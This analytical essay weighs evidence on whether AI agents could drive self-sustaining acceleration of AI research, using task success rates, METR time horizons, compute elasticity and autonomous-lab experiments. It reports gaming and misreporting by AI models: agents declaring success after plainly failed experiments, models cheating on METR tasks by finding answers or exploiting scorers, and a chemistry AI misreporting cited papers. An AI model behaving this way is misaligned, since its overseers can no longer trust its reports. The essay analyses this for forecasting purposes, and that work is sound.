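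Having agents attempt a task several times and checking for the right result doesn't work if the test is too expensive. For example, no company can do ten full-size training runs to find out which of ten agents was right. It also doesn't work if the checker makes the same mistake as the agent, which is a particular risk when both are copies of the same model. And some failures, such as deleting the only copy of a dataset, can't be undone by trying again.

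Human checkers are more independent but take time. If a person needs one hour to check each five-hour stage and one retry is allowed, checking takes about eight hours per project. If someone then has to redo the 37% of projects that fail, the average project still takes about 23 hours of human work. That is a useful saving over the 40 hours it takes without AI, but well short of automation.

### What makes work messy

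METR designed its original tasks so that a person or an agent could start without knowing anything about a particular company, and so that a program could usually score the result. Real work is messier. Lee points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026) that tasks in a real job depend on one another and involve other people, the goals shift, and people may disagree about whether the result is any good.

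Checking is harder when goals are vague, feedback is slow, the work involves other people, or mistakes are serious. If a manager asks for "a better test of honesty", an agent has to guess what would count as better, and a checker with the same vague instructions has no firm standard to apply. If feedback takes weeks, the agent may build several more stages on top of a mistake. Work with other people depends on things they agreed in conversation and never wrote down. If mistakes are serious, the company can't let the agent learn by making them.

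The success rates of OpenAI's agents vary widely with the kind of work. The agents succeeded on their own 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, 35% at launching them and 25% at writing code for the systems that run finished models. iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) adds 72% for answering technical questions and 29% for building the environments in which models train and take tests. The low rate for environments fits the idea that agents struggle with unclear goals, because whoever builds an environment has to decide what good behaviour looks like. The 25% rate for writing code is harder to explain this way, since engineers can test whether such code works and how fast it runs. It may be low because the code has to fit into a large system that many people maintain.

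Two new sets of tests suggest a weakness in AI models' judgement. METR published the first, a set of evaluations of public models, in November 2026 (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of the tasks. In one, the models designed new evaluations, and METR's staff scored them and found none useful. In the other, the models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

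Epoch AI ran the second set on its own work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six AI models tasks that Epoch AI's employees do. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, including the two with the highest scores on its capabilities index. METR and Epoch AI each judged the results by their own standards, and an evaluation that METR's staff wouldn't use might satisfy someone else. But a research agent would have to satisfy organisations like these.

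This weakness could plausibly last because of how AI companies train their models. They improve coding and mathematics with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts. As Newsroom America notes, this is much harder where success is ill-defined or takes a long time to confirm, as in choosing a research direction. Progress on such work would then depend on whether skills from coding and mathematics carry over. According to iXBT, OpenAI staff generally think they are still better than AI at picking promising ideas, but one pretraining specialist doubted that this would stay true for long.

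### Interventions and whole research projects

A success rate can include many tasks that agents completed only with human help. In OpenAI's September data, people intervened in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. If agents complete 70% of such tasks and people intervene in half of the successes, the agents complete only 35% on their own. The October figures above count only unaided successes, so they are a better guide to automation than the rates OpenAI published in September.

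In an intervention, someone notices that the agent has gone wrong and corrects it, as the checker does in the staged project. A count of interventions does not distinguish a one-line answer to a reasonable question from an afternoon spent rescuing the work, so a company should also record how many minutes each one takes. The count can also fall because busy people have stopped checking. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* notes that work that appears finished can contain mistakes that take substantial effort to correct. If nobody finds those mistakes, the company will record the work as a success without intervention.

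Few researchers have let agents carry out a whole project and then had experts judge the result. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two papers that human researchers had written but not yet published. The agents did all the engineering. The original authors rejected both resulting papers. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and got a similar result.

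This suggests that writing and running the code is no longer what stops an agent from producing good research. But two cases are too few to estimate how often agents fail. Even if experts would accept half of such papers, they would reject both papers in a sample of two a quarter of the time. The judges had also just answered the same questions themselves, so they knew the subject unusually well but may have preferred their own approach. A stronger test would mix AI and human papers on the same questions and give them to reviewers who don't know which is which.

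*Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) reports an earlier experiment in which six agents handled successive stages of research, from finding an idea to writing the paper. Three of the four attempts failed while the agents were implementing or evaluating the idea. The fourth produced a paper, which passed review at a 2025 conference that required AI systems to be the lead authors.

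Agents succeeded in one of four attempts at a six-stage project, which is what we would expect if each stage were about 79% reliable. With only four attempts, though, the result is consistent with a per-stage reliability anywhere from 43% to 96%. The ways the agents failed are more informative. They drifted from the planned method when it became difficult, lost track of earlier decisions, and declared success when the experiment had plainly failed. An agent that declares success after a plain failure is useless for checking its own work, and allowing it more retries won't help because it won't use them.

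These attempts used models more than a year old, and similar limits have moved quickly before. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* described AI models in 2025 as better than people for the first two hours of METR's RE-Bench research tasks and worse after that. Whether newer models still fail in the same ways matters more for forecasts than how many failures there were in the first attempts.

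### Running out of long tasks

METR's measurements became unreliable at the task lengths that matter most for research. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) explains that most of its original tasks took contractors eight hours or less. By the time METR tested Mythos Preview, only five of its 228 tasks were 16 hours or longer. Five tasks are too few to reliably distinguish an agent that succeeds 50% of the time from one that succeeds 80% of the time. With one attempt at each task, the first agent would still get at least four right 19% of the time, and the second would get three or fewer right 26% of the time. Lee reports that the interval for Claude Opus 4.6's estimated horizon of about 12 hours ran from 5 to 66 hours.

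Adding long tasks is slow and expensive because METR needs to know how long people take to do them, for comparison. If three people each did 20 month-long tasks, they would need 9,600 hours in total, or about five years of full-time work. When nobody completes a task, METR has to estimate how long it would take.

Cheating makes the problem worse. An agent cheats when it gets a passing score without doing what the task asks, for example by finding the answers or exploiting a flaw in the scoring program. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the estimated 50% horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and over 270 hours if it counted as success. METR considered neither figure robust. With so few long tasks, changing the results on a handful of them can shift the estimate greatly. The higher figure is almost no evidence about whether the model could complete a seven-week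 project. In real research, an agent that fakes a result when it gets stuck is worse than one that stops, because whoever checks the work must look for deception as well as error.

The November update added much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. If a working week here means a 50% horizon of 40 hours, and the 80% horizon is still about a fifth as long, these models are 80% reliable on tasks that take a person about one working day.

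ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's time horizons in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, accounting for uncertainty in how long tasks take people and for people who tried a task and failed. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could raise or lower the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3. ErnestScribbler could not rule out that METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, which could also change the doubling time. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks taking people 2 to 30 minutes are about equally difficult for AI. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, even though both are tenfold increases. This means some of the early growth in time horizons took less improvement than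 the chart implied.

Naam calculates from internal company data that agents reach 80% success only on tasks that take people about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He adjusted the OpenAI figure upward to account for vague requests and faulty tools. Extrapolating METR's results from capability scores would give a figure 33 times higher for OpenAI. Part of the gap may come from how people estimate task length. METR times skilled people who are new to the problem, and Naam notes that a specialist could be up to ten times faster. If OpenAI's estimates assume a specialist, the real gap could be only about threefold.

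Even a 33-fold gap is only about five doublings, so if it stayed constant and horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months, real work would trail the benchmark by about 18 months. A threefold gap would mean a lag of about six months. Naam thinks the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly than the benchmark trend between June and October. Progress on longer tasks looks faster. OpenAI's agents did better on four-to-eight-hour tasks in October than on two-to-four-hour tasks in March, so the task length they could handle at the March success rate more than doubled in seven months. OpenAI warns that staff may have changed which tasks they delegate, which could distort either trend.

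### Thresholds for changing a forecast

A longer METR horizon should not by itself raise a forecast much, because most people who follow the subject already expect growth at about the current pace. At that pace, the 50% horizon would go from a week to a month of human work in about seven months. The thresholds below are rough proposals and apply to real research tasks.

| Measure | Late 2026 | Would raise a forecast | Would lower a forecast |
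|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided success on four-to-eight-hour research tasks | 35% at OpenAI | 80% by the end of 2027 | Below 50% at the end of 2027 |
| Unaided success on 40-hour research projects, with outside experts judging | No good estimate | 80% by the end of 2028 | Below 20% at the end of 2028 |
| Successful four-to-eight-hour tasks that need an intervention | Over half at OpenAI, up to July | Under 10%, with equally close checking | Still about half after two more generations of models |
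| Stages with a serious fault that nobody catches at the time | No good estimate | Under 1% | Over 5% |

OpenAI's agents could reach the first threshold, 80%, just by continuing their recent trend. They went from 13% to 35% in seven months, which multiplied their odds of success by 3.6. If the odds keep growing at that rate, the agents will pass 80% around September 2027. Suppose the forecaster who starts at 20% gives them an 85% chance of passing it by the end of 2027 if a self-sustaining acceleration is coming, and a 55% chance if it isn't. Her forecast would rise only to 28% if they passed it by then, and would fall to 8% if they didn't.

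Reliable week-long projects would be much more surprising. If she gives the second threshold a 65% chance of being reached with an acceleration and 15% without one, reaching it would raise her forecast to 52% and missing it would lower it to 9%. An auditor would have to choose the projects at random, and about 100 would be enough to estimate the success rate. Showing that an agent is 98.7% reliable on a single stage would take about 230 consecutive successes.

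Evidence of better reliability would be a fall in both interventions and uncaught faults. If interventions fall while faults rise, people are probably checking less. An eight-stage project would have a 92% chance of having no faults if the fault rate were 1% per stage, but only a 66% chance if it were 5%. The defect tracking that Chan and colleagues propose could measure this rate if experts recheck the work several months later, when more mistakes will have come to light.

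Agents could also get better at tasks with a clear score without becoming much more useful for the research that builds the next model. Forecasters should lower their estimates if METR's 50% horizon passes a month while unaided success on OpenAI's four-to-eight-hour tasks stays below half, unless staff have simply started giving the agents harder work.

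## Whether gains come from AI labour or from more computing power

Anthropic spent $433 million on computing and infrastructure in 2023. By the third quarter of 2026, it was spending at a rate of almost $40 billion a year, according to Epoch AI. Its researchers also got far better AI agents over the same period. If its models now improve faster, either change could be the cause.

Suppose a company doubles both its research labour and its experimental compute in a year, and its research output doubles. The labour may have produced the whole gain, the compute may have, or neither may have helped without the other. All three explanations fit, and they would still fit after ten such years. To tell them apart, researchers need a time or place where one input grew and the other didn't.

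The source of the gains matters because an acceleration is self-sustaining only if it continues after the supply of chips stops growing. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause Anthropic's recent acceleration, but that does not rule out the compute used for trial runs, which is a separate input.

### When thinking can replace experiments

Consider a company with enough chips for 100 trial runs a month, five of which find something useful. It then gets ten times as much AI labour but no more chips. If the agents can work out in advance which ideas will fail, the company might find something useful in 50 of its 100 runs. If nobody can tell without testing, the extra agents only add ideas to the queue, and still only five runs find something useful. Labour and compute are substitutes to the extent that better thinking can make up for missing experiments, and otherwise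 complements. A success rate of 50% can only double once more, however good the thinking. After that, finding more without extra chips would require smaller experiments or bigger discoveries.

Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If labour and compute start out equally important, a standard formula is

research effort = (½L^ρ + ½E^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

L is labour and E is experimental compute, each as a multiple of today's amount. The inputs are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. If σ is 1, the formula becomes the square root of L × E. The table shows how much research effort grows if labour increases and compute stays fixed.

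| σ | Labour doubles | Ten times the labour | A hundred times the labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 1.5 | 4.6 | 35 |
| 1 | 1.4 | 3.2 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If σ is 0.5, research effort can never quite double, however many agents the company runs. But the top three rows are almost the same when labour only doubles, so a company can learn little from modest gains in labour about what a hundredfold gain would do.

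### Opposite answers from the same four laboratories

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ from the spending of OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to staff over that decade. A company trying to keep its costs down will respond by using more compute per employee, and the increase will be larger if compute can do the work of staff. In their basic model, σ is the percentage rise in compute per employee for each 1% rise in wages relative to the price of compute.

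Using 27 yearly observations, they estimated σ at 2.58, which would make labour and compute strong substitutes. They then allowed for the possibility that larger AI models need larger experiments, by measuring research compute as the number of nearly full-size training runs it could support. This lowered the estimate to −0.10. σ can't be negative in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra labour is useless without extra experiments.

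The same history supports both results because a unit of computing got cheaper while a full-size experiment got more expensive. The companies spent a growing share of their research budgets on compute. That suggests compute was replacing something else if its price is measured per unit, but that the companies couldn't do without it if the price is measured per full-size experiment.

If σ is above 1, AI researchers can keep raising research effort on a fixed stock of chips, and whether progress accelerates depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find. If σ is below 1, research effort on those chips has an upper limit. Progress could still accelerate if each discovery made the next one easy enough to find, but Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible because it would allow an intelligence explosion with a fixed number of human researchers.

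The data are weak because Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute. They assumed that it was a third of training compute at every company in every year, based on one press report about OpenAI in 2024. If experiments took 90% of the combined total that year, as in the later estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, the true ratio was 27 times the assumed one. This error doesn't affect the results if the true ratio stayed constant, but both results could be wrong if it changed. The full-size-experiment model is more sensitive to such a change, because in that model a constant ratio means that the number of experiments each company could run never changed. That number is one of the two inputs whose effects Whitfill and Wu were trying to compare.

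The basic model is also fragile. When Whitfill and Wu calculated compute prices differently, its σ fell from 2.58 to 0.89, slightly on the complements side. Adding the size of training runs to the calculation reversed the result, which should not have happened if the basic model were right. However, the basic model relies on better data. Whitfill and Wu leave the question open, and neither number should change a forecast much.

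### Progress that depends on scale

The two models disagree about whether small experiments can stand in for large ones. The history of algorithmic progress offers some evidence, though researchers also disagree about how fast that progress has been. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares three estimates. Epoch AI estimates that the necessary compute halves every eight months, a gain of about 2.8-fold a year; Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, guesses fourfold; and the falling prices of open models suggest threefold. Cunningham and colleagues estimate 3.5-fold for the whole development process, compared with Epoch AI's newer figure of tenfold. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* gives only about 1.6-fold when the amount of data and model size stay fixed.

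Some of these estimates include only pretraining, while others include later training, where much recent progress has happened. The usual method is to work out how much a model should have improved from extra compute and credit the rest of the improvement to algorithms. But if an algorithm works better on larger training runs, this method credits the algorithm with gains that also required more chips.

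Gundlach and colleagues found that the efficiency gained from a better design can depend heavily on the scale of training. They compared the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM. The LSTM needed about eight times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a low level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a higher one. Extrapolating to 2023 training budgets, they estimate that the switch to early Transformers made training about 350 times as efficient. A better rule for dividing compute between larger models and more data added a further 3.7-fold gain. Measured in doublings, these two changes account for 88% of the total gain they could reconstruct for 2012 to 2023, which was 3,360-fold, or about 2.1-fold a year.

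Their experiments used models with at most 29 million parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), so the extrapolation is long. The extrapolation also ends before the recent gains from reinforcement learning. But if efficiency has grown 2.1-fold a year rather than threefold, the threshold in Cunningham and colleagues' calculation rises from 15% to about 23% more research effort per ECI point.

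Gundlach and colleagues also show that efficiency can appear to grow without anyone having a new idea. If a company trains the same kind of Transformer on ever more compute, its efficiency rises by about 63% a year relative to an LSTM but stays flat relative to an ordinary Transformer. The 63% annual gain would also disappear if compute stopped growing.

Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case, in which

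capability = (the smaller of A and T) × T

where A is algorithmic efficiency and T is training compute. If T is fixed at 100, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000. Raising A from 100 to 1,000 adds nothing until the company gets more chips. AI researchers could make excellent discoveries in such a world and capability would still stand still.

A fixed supply of chips could also prevent some discoveries, because an algorithm that is only useful at large scale may look unimpressive, or even harmful, in a small test. Past efficiency gains will probably overstate what AI could do on fixed compute, unless companies switch to methods that suit small runs.

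### Picking the low apples

Having enough chips doesn't guarantee that more AI labour will keep paying off. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an agent improving an algorithm to a robot picking apples. It works cheaply and quickly but can't reach the top of the tree. Their equation is

share of apples remaining = λe^(−hH − aG) + (1 − λ)e^(−hH)

where λ is the share of apples within the robot's reach, H and G are spending on people and agents, and h and a are how quickly each finds apples.

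Suppose the tree has 100 apples and the robot can reach 40 of them. For every $1,000, people pick about 1% of what is left on the whole tree, and the robot picks about 10% of what is left within its reach. After $10,000, the robot alone would have picked 25 apples and people alone would have picked 10. After $30,000, the totals would be 38 and 26. People would catch up just after $50,000, when the robot has almost nothing left to pick. A sensible owner would switch from the robot to people much earlier, after about $18,000, when the next dollar buys as many apples from people as from the robot.

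In this model, each new generation of AI produces a jump in progress, after which progress returns to roughly its old pace, unlike models in which AI permanently multiplies researchers' output. Running the same agent twice doesn't double the gain. The jumps could still add up to a self-sustaining acceleration if each doubling of the agents' reach let them more than double the reach of the next generation. That depends on how many useful ideas lie just beyond what agents can find now.

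Cunningham and Shetty cite an experiment by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, whose agent tried about 700 changes to a small training program in two days. About 20 helped, cutting training time by about 11%, but Karpathy did not regard any as groundbreaking. Cunningham and Shetty's model leaves out the help AI gives to human researchers and the cost of experiments. They are also unsure how much agents can achieve. In one place they estimate that, as of March 2026, agents could do the equivalent of about a week of professional work on a leading algorithm, and in another they estimate about a month.

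METR calls the point where people catch up the expenditure horizon, which is the budget at which people and an agent would make equal progress. METR tested six AI models on NanoGPT, starting from the March 2026 record training time of about 86 seconds. Each model had a budget of up to $10,000 over five days and 32 chips for trial runs. METR then re-ran the solutions reported as improvements, because training times vary by chance.

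To estimate the cost of human labour, METR interviewed two leading contributors, who estimated that six of their records, which together brought a 9.8% improvement, had taken about 140 hours. METR also had an AI model estimate the work behind every record. METR settled on about 16 hours for each 1% gain, which at $150 an hour gives roughly the $2,500 quoted earlier.

GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress, so their horizons were zero. Claude Opus 4.8 gained the most, about 1.5%, and had a horizon of $3,300. GPT-5.5 gained about 1% and had a horizon of $2,300. The project's maintainer would have accepted changes worth roughly 50% to 60% of these gains and rejected others as too brittle. The horizons depend heavily on the estimate of how much people need to spend for each 1% gain. At $10,000 per 1%, the horizon for Opus 4.8 is $14,400, and at $1,000 it is $120.

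Trial runs made up 70 to 90% of most agents' costs. The two human contributors set 25 records between them, and each spent only $3,000 to $4,000 on computing for those records, less than a tenth of what their time was worth. One told METR that "the bottleneck was ideas, not compute". The agents made up for weaker ideas by testing more of them, and GPT-5.5 alone produced about 650 variants. METR thinks its setup encouraged waste by giving agents constant access to the chips. Even so, the results are some evidence against the hope that AI labour will need fewer experiments.

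Testing hundreds of variants is affordable only because a NanoGPT run takes under two minutes. Newer AI models may already have higher expenditure horizons than the ones METR tested. A model that got better returns than people at any level of spending would have no expenditure horizon. Finding this in several costly areas of research would justify a large increase in a forecast.

### Signs that labour is enough

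*Evidence that would update me towards a software-only fast takeoff*, a post on the forum LessWrong, lists observations that would suggest AI can accelerate progress through better software alone. It treats most of the following as strong evidence.

One sign that gains come from AI labour would be progress that keeps accelerating after chip production nears its limits. Nobody can check this yet, since compute spending at Anthropic and OpenAI is still growing several-fold a year. Forecasters should look at the compute each company uses for experiments, not the world's supply of chips, because a company can move chips from serving customers to research. Continued acceleration on fixed experimental and training compute would be very hard to explain without AI labour. A slowdown would be more ambiguous, because it could mean that AI researchers had run out of experiments, or that their new algorithms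 needed larger training runs to show their value.

Another is that groups with little compute, such as universities and Chinese companies under export restrictions, keep making large contributions to algorithms. The post concedes that leading companies may have already made the same discoveries and kept them secret. A group with little compute by today's standards may also have as much as a leading company had three years ago, since Anthropic's whole computing budget in 2023 was about 1% of its current yearly rate. An advance made on a few chips would be more convincing than one from a company with thousands.

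The post also proposes looking for findings from small experiments that work on large models, and at least one already has. Muon is an optimiser, the procedure that adjusts a model's parameters during training. A contributor developed it in October 2024 on NanoGPT, where it cut training time by 21%. Cunningham and Shetty note that developers have since used it for much larger models, including Kimi K2, which has a trillion parameters. But people remember Muon because it worked, so it doesn't show how often small experiments are a reliable guide. To find out, researchers would have to choose a set of small-scale findings in advance and test all of them at full scale. If 40 out of 50 kept most of their benefit, compute would look like a much weaker bottleneck than if five did.

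The post gives medium weight to companies that make up for less compute with more talented staff. It gives less weight to AI's gains in coding, because once AI does all the research, the main constraint will probably be judgement about what to try.

One commenter objects that none of this may matter, because superintelligence might depend on a mental ability that people can hardly increase but AI eventually can, such as learning from very few experiments or inventing centuries' worth of theory. If so, measuring research before AI has that ability is like trying to predict how fast COVID-19 would spread by counting the years before it appeared. The post's author replies that early AI researchers will probably resemble a large human workforce, so weak returns now make an acceleration less likely to start. The commenter answers that failure at one level of capability doesn't rule out success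 at the next.

The commenter is right about that, but repeated failures should still lower a forecast. Suppose the forecaster who starts at 20% spreads that probability evenly over the next ten levels of AI capability. If AI passes three of them without a self-sustaining acceleration, her forecast falls to 15%, and after eight it falls to 5%.

### Varying labour and compute separately

A company could separate the effect of AI labour from that of more computing power by running the randomised comparisons that Cunningham and colleagues proposed. The table uses the same formula as before to show the progress we would expect from four arrangements of labour and computing power, relative to an ordinary team.

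| Team's resources | Substitutes (σ = 2.58) | σ = 1 | Complements (σ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual labour and compute | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Ten times the labour, usual compute | 4.6 | 3.2 | 1.8 |
| Usual labour, a tenth of the compute | 0.46 | 0.32 | 0.18 |
| Ten times the labour, a tenth of the compute | 3.5 | 1.0 | 0.20 |

The bottom row is the most useful because its predictions differ about 18-fold. It also resembles the future that forecasters disagree about, in which AI labour is plentiful and chips are scarce. Testing it would be comparatively cheap, because the company would take experimental compute from some teams instead of buying more. To detect a twofold difference, each arrangement would need about 16 projects, as in the audit trial described earlier, or 64 in all.

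"Ten times the labour" has to include people's work, because if people do most of a team's research, multiplying its agents by ten raises total labour much less than tenfold. Some teams should get more agents and others better ones, because the apple-picking model predicts that extra copies will soon stop helping. The company should measure progress every month for at least six months, since a shorter trial could end before the easy improvements run out. Teams would need to work on separate problems and not share results until the end. People who don't know which team made each discovery should then test it in a larger training run and record how much compute it saves.

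The forecaster could decide in advance how to respond to the results of the teams with ten times the labour and a tenth of the compute. The chances below are rough judgements.

| Progress compared with ordinary teams | Chance if a self-sustaining acceleration is coming | Chance if it is not | New forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least as much | 50% | 15% | 45% |
| Between 30% and 100% as much | 35% | 40% | 18% |
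| Less than 30% as much | 15% | 45% | 8% |

She should raise her forecast to 45% only if the result holds in several kinds of research, including some where testing is expensive. She would learn little about designing new models from a good result on making code run faster. She should not lower her forecast to zero after a poor result, because later AI may choose experiments much better.

OpenAI may already have the records for a rougher test, because security restrictions limited the use of its newest models in the summer of 2026. If the restrictions reached some teams earlier than others, OpenAI could compare how much each team's research slowed while its experimental compute stayed about the same. A large slowdown would suggest that the newest models had been contributing a lot. If research hardly slowed, either the older models were good enough or compute was limiting the pace of research.

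## Research that needs laboratories, factories and chips

If software research stops producing gains, further acceleration will depend on better chips, more chips, and discoveries that need laboratory tests. Each requires physical work that faster AI reasoning alone can't speed up.

If AI designs the chips and runs the factories, the extra compute becomes part of the feedback loop rather than an outside input. An acceleration that includes hardware could therefore go much further than one in software alone, but its pace would depend on how quickly the hardware could be built.

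### Software, chip design and chip production

In 2025, Tom Davidson and two colleagues at Forethought distinguished three feedback loops, in software, chip technology and chip production. The loops run at very different speeds.

| Loop | What AI improves | Physical step | Rough length of a cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Training methods, data and code | Running chips that already exist | Minutes for a small trial, months for a new flagship model |
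| Chip design | How much each chip can do | Manufacturing and testing the new design | Two to three years |
| Chip production | How many chips there are | Building and equipping factories | Two to four years |

Nvidia, the largest designer of AI chips, announced new architectures for data centres in 2020, 2022 and 2024. Manufacturing takes up a good part of each two-year cycle. In 2021 the Semiconductor Industry Association, an American trade body, estimated that a silicon wafer spends 14 to 20 weeks in an advanced factory, and that packaging and testing the chips adds about six more. The finished chips may then go unused until a data centre has enough electricity to run them.

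Building new factories takes even longer. A 2021 CSET paper found that chip factories took an average of just under two years to build. TSMC, which makes most of the world's advanced chips, began building its first Arizona factory in 2021 and started volume production there in late 2024.

Despite its slow start, chip production may have the greatest long-run potential. The economists Trammell and Korinek conclude that fully automating production would greatly raise economic growth even without automated research, because machines could build more machines. Automating research alone might not have this effect.

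### AI in chip design

Google already uses AI to design parts of the chips on which it trains AI. In 2021 its researchers described a system, later named AlphaChip, that arranges the large blocks of a chip in under six hours, a job that could take engineers months. Google DeepMind reported in 2024 that AlphaChip had placed 10 blocks in one generation of the company's AI chips and 25 in a later one. In the later generation, it shortened the wiring by about 6% compared with human layouts. In 2025 the company reported that AlphaEvolve, an agent that improves code, had removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit in a forthcoming chip.

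Outside researchers dispute AlphaChip's advantage. In 2023 a team at the University of California San Diego rebuilt the method and found that older algorithms usually did at least as well. Google replied that the team had skipped an important training stage and used far less compute. The production layouts are secret, so outsiders can't settle the argument by measuring them.

Even if Google is right, faster layout shortens the whole cycle very little. Suppose a chip takes 24 months to design, including 2 for layout, and 6 months to manufacture. Cutting layout to a few hours would reduce the total from 30 months to about 28, making the cycle 1.07 times as fast. If AI made all the design work ten times as fast, the total would fall to 8.4 months, making the cycle 3.6 times as fast. But if the first batch had a fault that required a second manufacturing run, the total would rise to 14.4 months,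 12 of them spent on manufacturing.

### A 40-day research cycle

Many kinds of laboratory research offer AI less room for speedups than chip design does. In a 40-day cycle, for example, researchers might spend 10 days analysing results and planning, and 30 days making and testing the next samples. If AI makes the analysis and planning ten times faster, the cycle shortens to 31 days, making it about 1.3 times as fast. Even if that work were instant, the cycle would take 30 days. Larger gains require faster physical work or fewer cycles. The table shows a project that originally needs six cycles.

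| Changes made | Days per cycle | Cycles | Total days | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 6 | 240 | 1 |
| Analysis ten times faster | 31 | 6 | 186 | 1.3 |
| The same, and better choices halve the number of cycles | 31 | 3 | 93 | 2.6 |
| The same, and robots halve the making and testing time | 16 | 3 | 48 | 5 |

Simulation can reduce the number of cycles by ruling out bad designs before anyone makes them. Running experiments in parallel can also reduce it, because a laboratory that tests 100 samples at once may learn in one cycle what used to take several. Parallel runs help much less when researchers need the result of one experiment to choose the next.

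### A closed loop, step by step

In a closed loop, a system proposes an experiment, makes the samples, measures them and uses the result to revise its next proposal. *Molecular LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of AI in chemistry, does not count a robot that replays a fixed procedure as a closed loop, because the measurement has to change what the system decides.

A project from October 2026 shows how much laboratory research AI can now do. The company Molecule.one connected its chemistry platform, Maria, and its robotic laboratory to Google's Gemini 4 Argon. IT之家's *从提出构想到试验分析，AI 已能自主推进化学发现* gives the dates and the division of work.

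| Step | AI and robots | People |
|---|---|---|
| Propose | Chose a reaction and wrote a detailed plan in three days; later laid out 384 experiments in 30 minutes | Asked for valuable new reagents and a method that uses a single vessel; revised the plan |
| Make | Ran the 384 experiments | Designed the laboratory; ran some follow-up experiments themselves |
| Measure | Analysed the data | Examined the products and found out why the reaction had failed |
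| Revise | Planned and ran 96 more experiments | Told the AI to replace the faulty ingredient |

The aim was to remove a single nitrogen atom from a molecule so that two common building blocks of drugs would join. The project began on 2 October, and the robots started on the first batch on the 14th. Six days later the analysis showed promising intermediate products, but the nitrogen was still there. Two ingredients used in nearly all the experiments reacted badly with each other, which neither the chemists nor the AI had foreseen. One experiment without that pair had worked. In the next batch 37 of 96 attempts succeeded, and in the final single-vessel test six of seven did. By 1 November the team had shown that the reaction worked on a wide range of starting materials.

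Planning the first batch took 30 minutes of a 30-day project, so a faster planner would have saved almost no time. The mistake about the ingredients delayed the project by at least eight days, and an AI that knew enough chemistry to avoid it would have shortened the project by about a quarter. This suggests that laboratory research would gain more from smarter AI than from faster AI. However, the results come from the AI's own developers and cover a single reaction. The developers also found that the AI had misreported some of the papers it cited.

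### Where the time and money go

In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues describe a longer run by OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks, which aimed to make proteins more cheaply using the contents of broken-open bacteria instead of living cells. GPT-5 chose the mixtures, and robots prepared them on 384-well plates and measured how much of a fluorescent test protein each one produced. GPT-5 then used the results to choose the next round of mixtures. Over six rounds, the cost of a gram of protein fell to $422, compared with $698 for the best published method.

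The six rounds took six months, or about 30 days each, but the mixtures usually incubated for only 20 hours, less than 3% of an average round. The rest of the time included preparing and loading ingredients, running as many as 146 plates in a round, buying new reagents that GPT-5 had suggested, and fixing inaccurate dispensing. The last three rounds took two months, so a laboratory like this can work much faster without speeding up the chemistry.

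The run is weaker evidence about what GPT-5 contributed. Before the fourth round, Ginkgo's staff switched to a different DNA template and improved the bacterial extract. They also gave GPT-5 internet access, data-analysis tools and the paper that described the previous record. Performance jumped in that round, but how much each change contributed is unknown. OpenAI emphasises that GPT-5 set the new record within three rounds of getting these resources, but the staff introduced the better materials at the same time. The $698 figure also comes from the earlier publication rather than from a test alongside the new mixtures.

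Smith and colleagues report that reagents and consumables, not staff, account for most of the cost of experiments in an autonomous laboratory. If so, free AI labour would not make each experiment much cheaper. AI would lower the cost of a discovery mainly by choosing better experiments.

*A Physical Testbed for Self-Driving Laboratories* (2026) tested this on a small scale with a much simpler task. A robot mixed dyes to match a target colour spectrum, and either a language model or Bayesian optimisation, a standard statistical method, chose each mixture. The language model needed fewer attempts. This is only weak evidence that AI will need fewer experiments elsewhere, because there were just six runs of 48 attempts each, and mistakes matter much less with dyes than with most research materials.

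### What robots can and can't take over

Some loops already run fast. The PoLARIS platform, built by researchers at North Carolina State University and Brown University, completed 120 experiments on light-emitting nanomaterials in 12 hours, or one every six minutes. The reactions took place in small droplets flowing past a sensor, so no robot had to handle samples.

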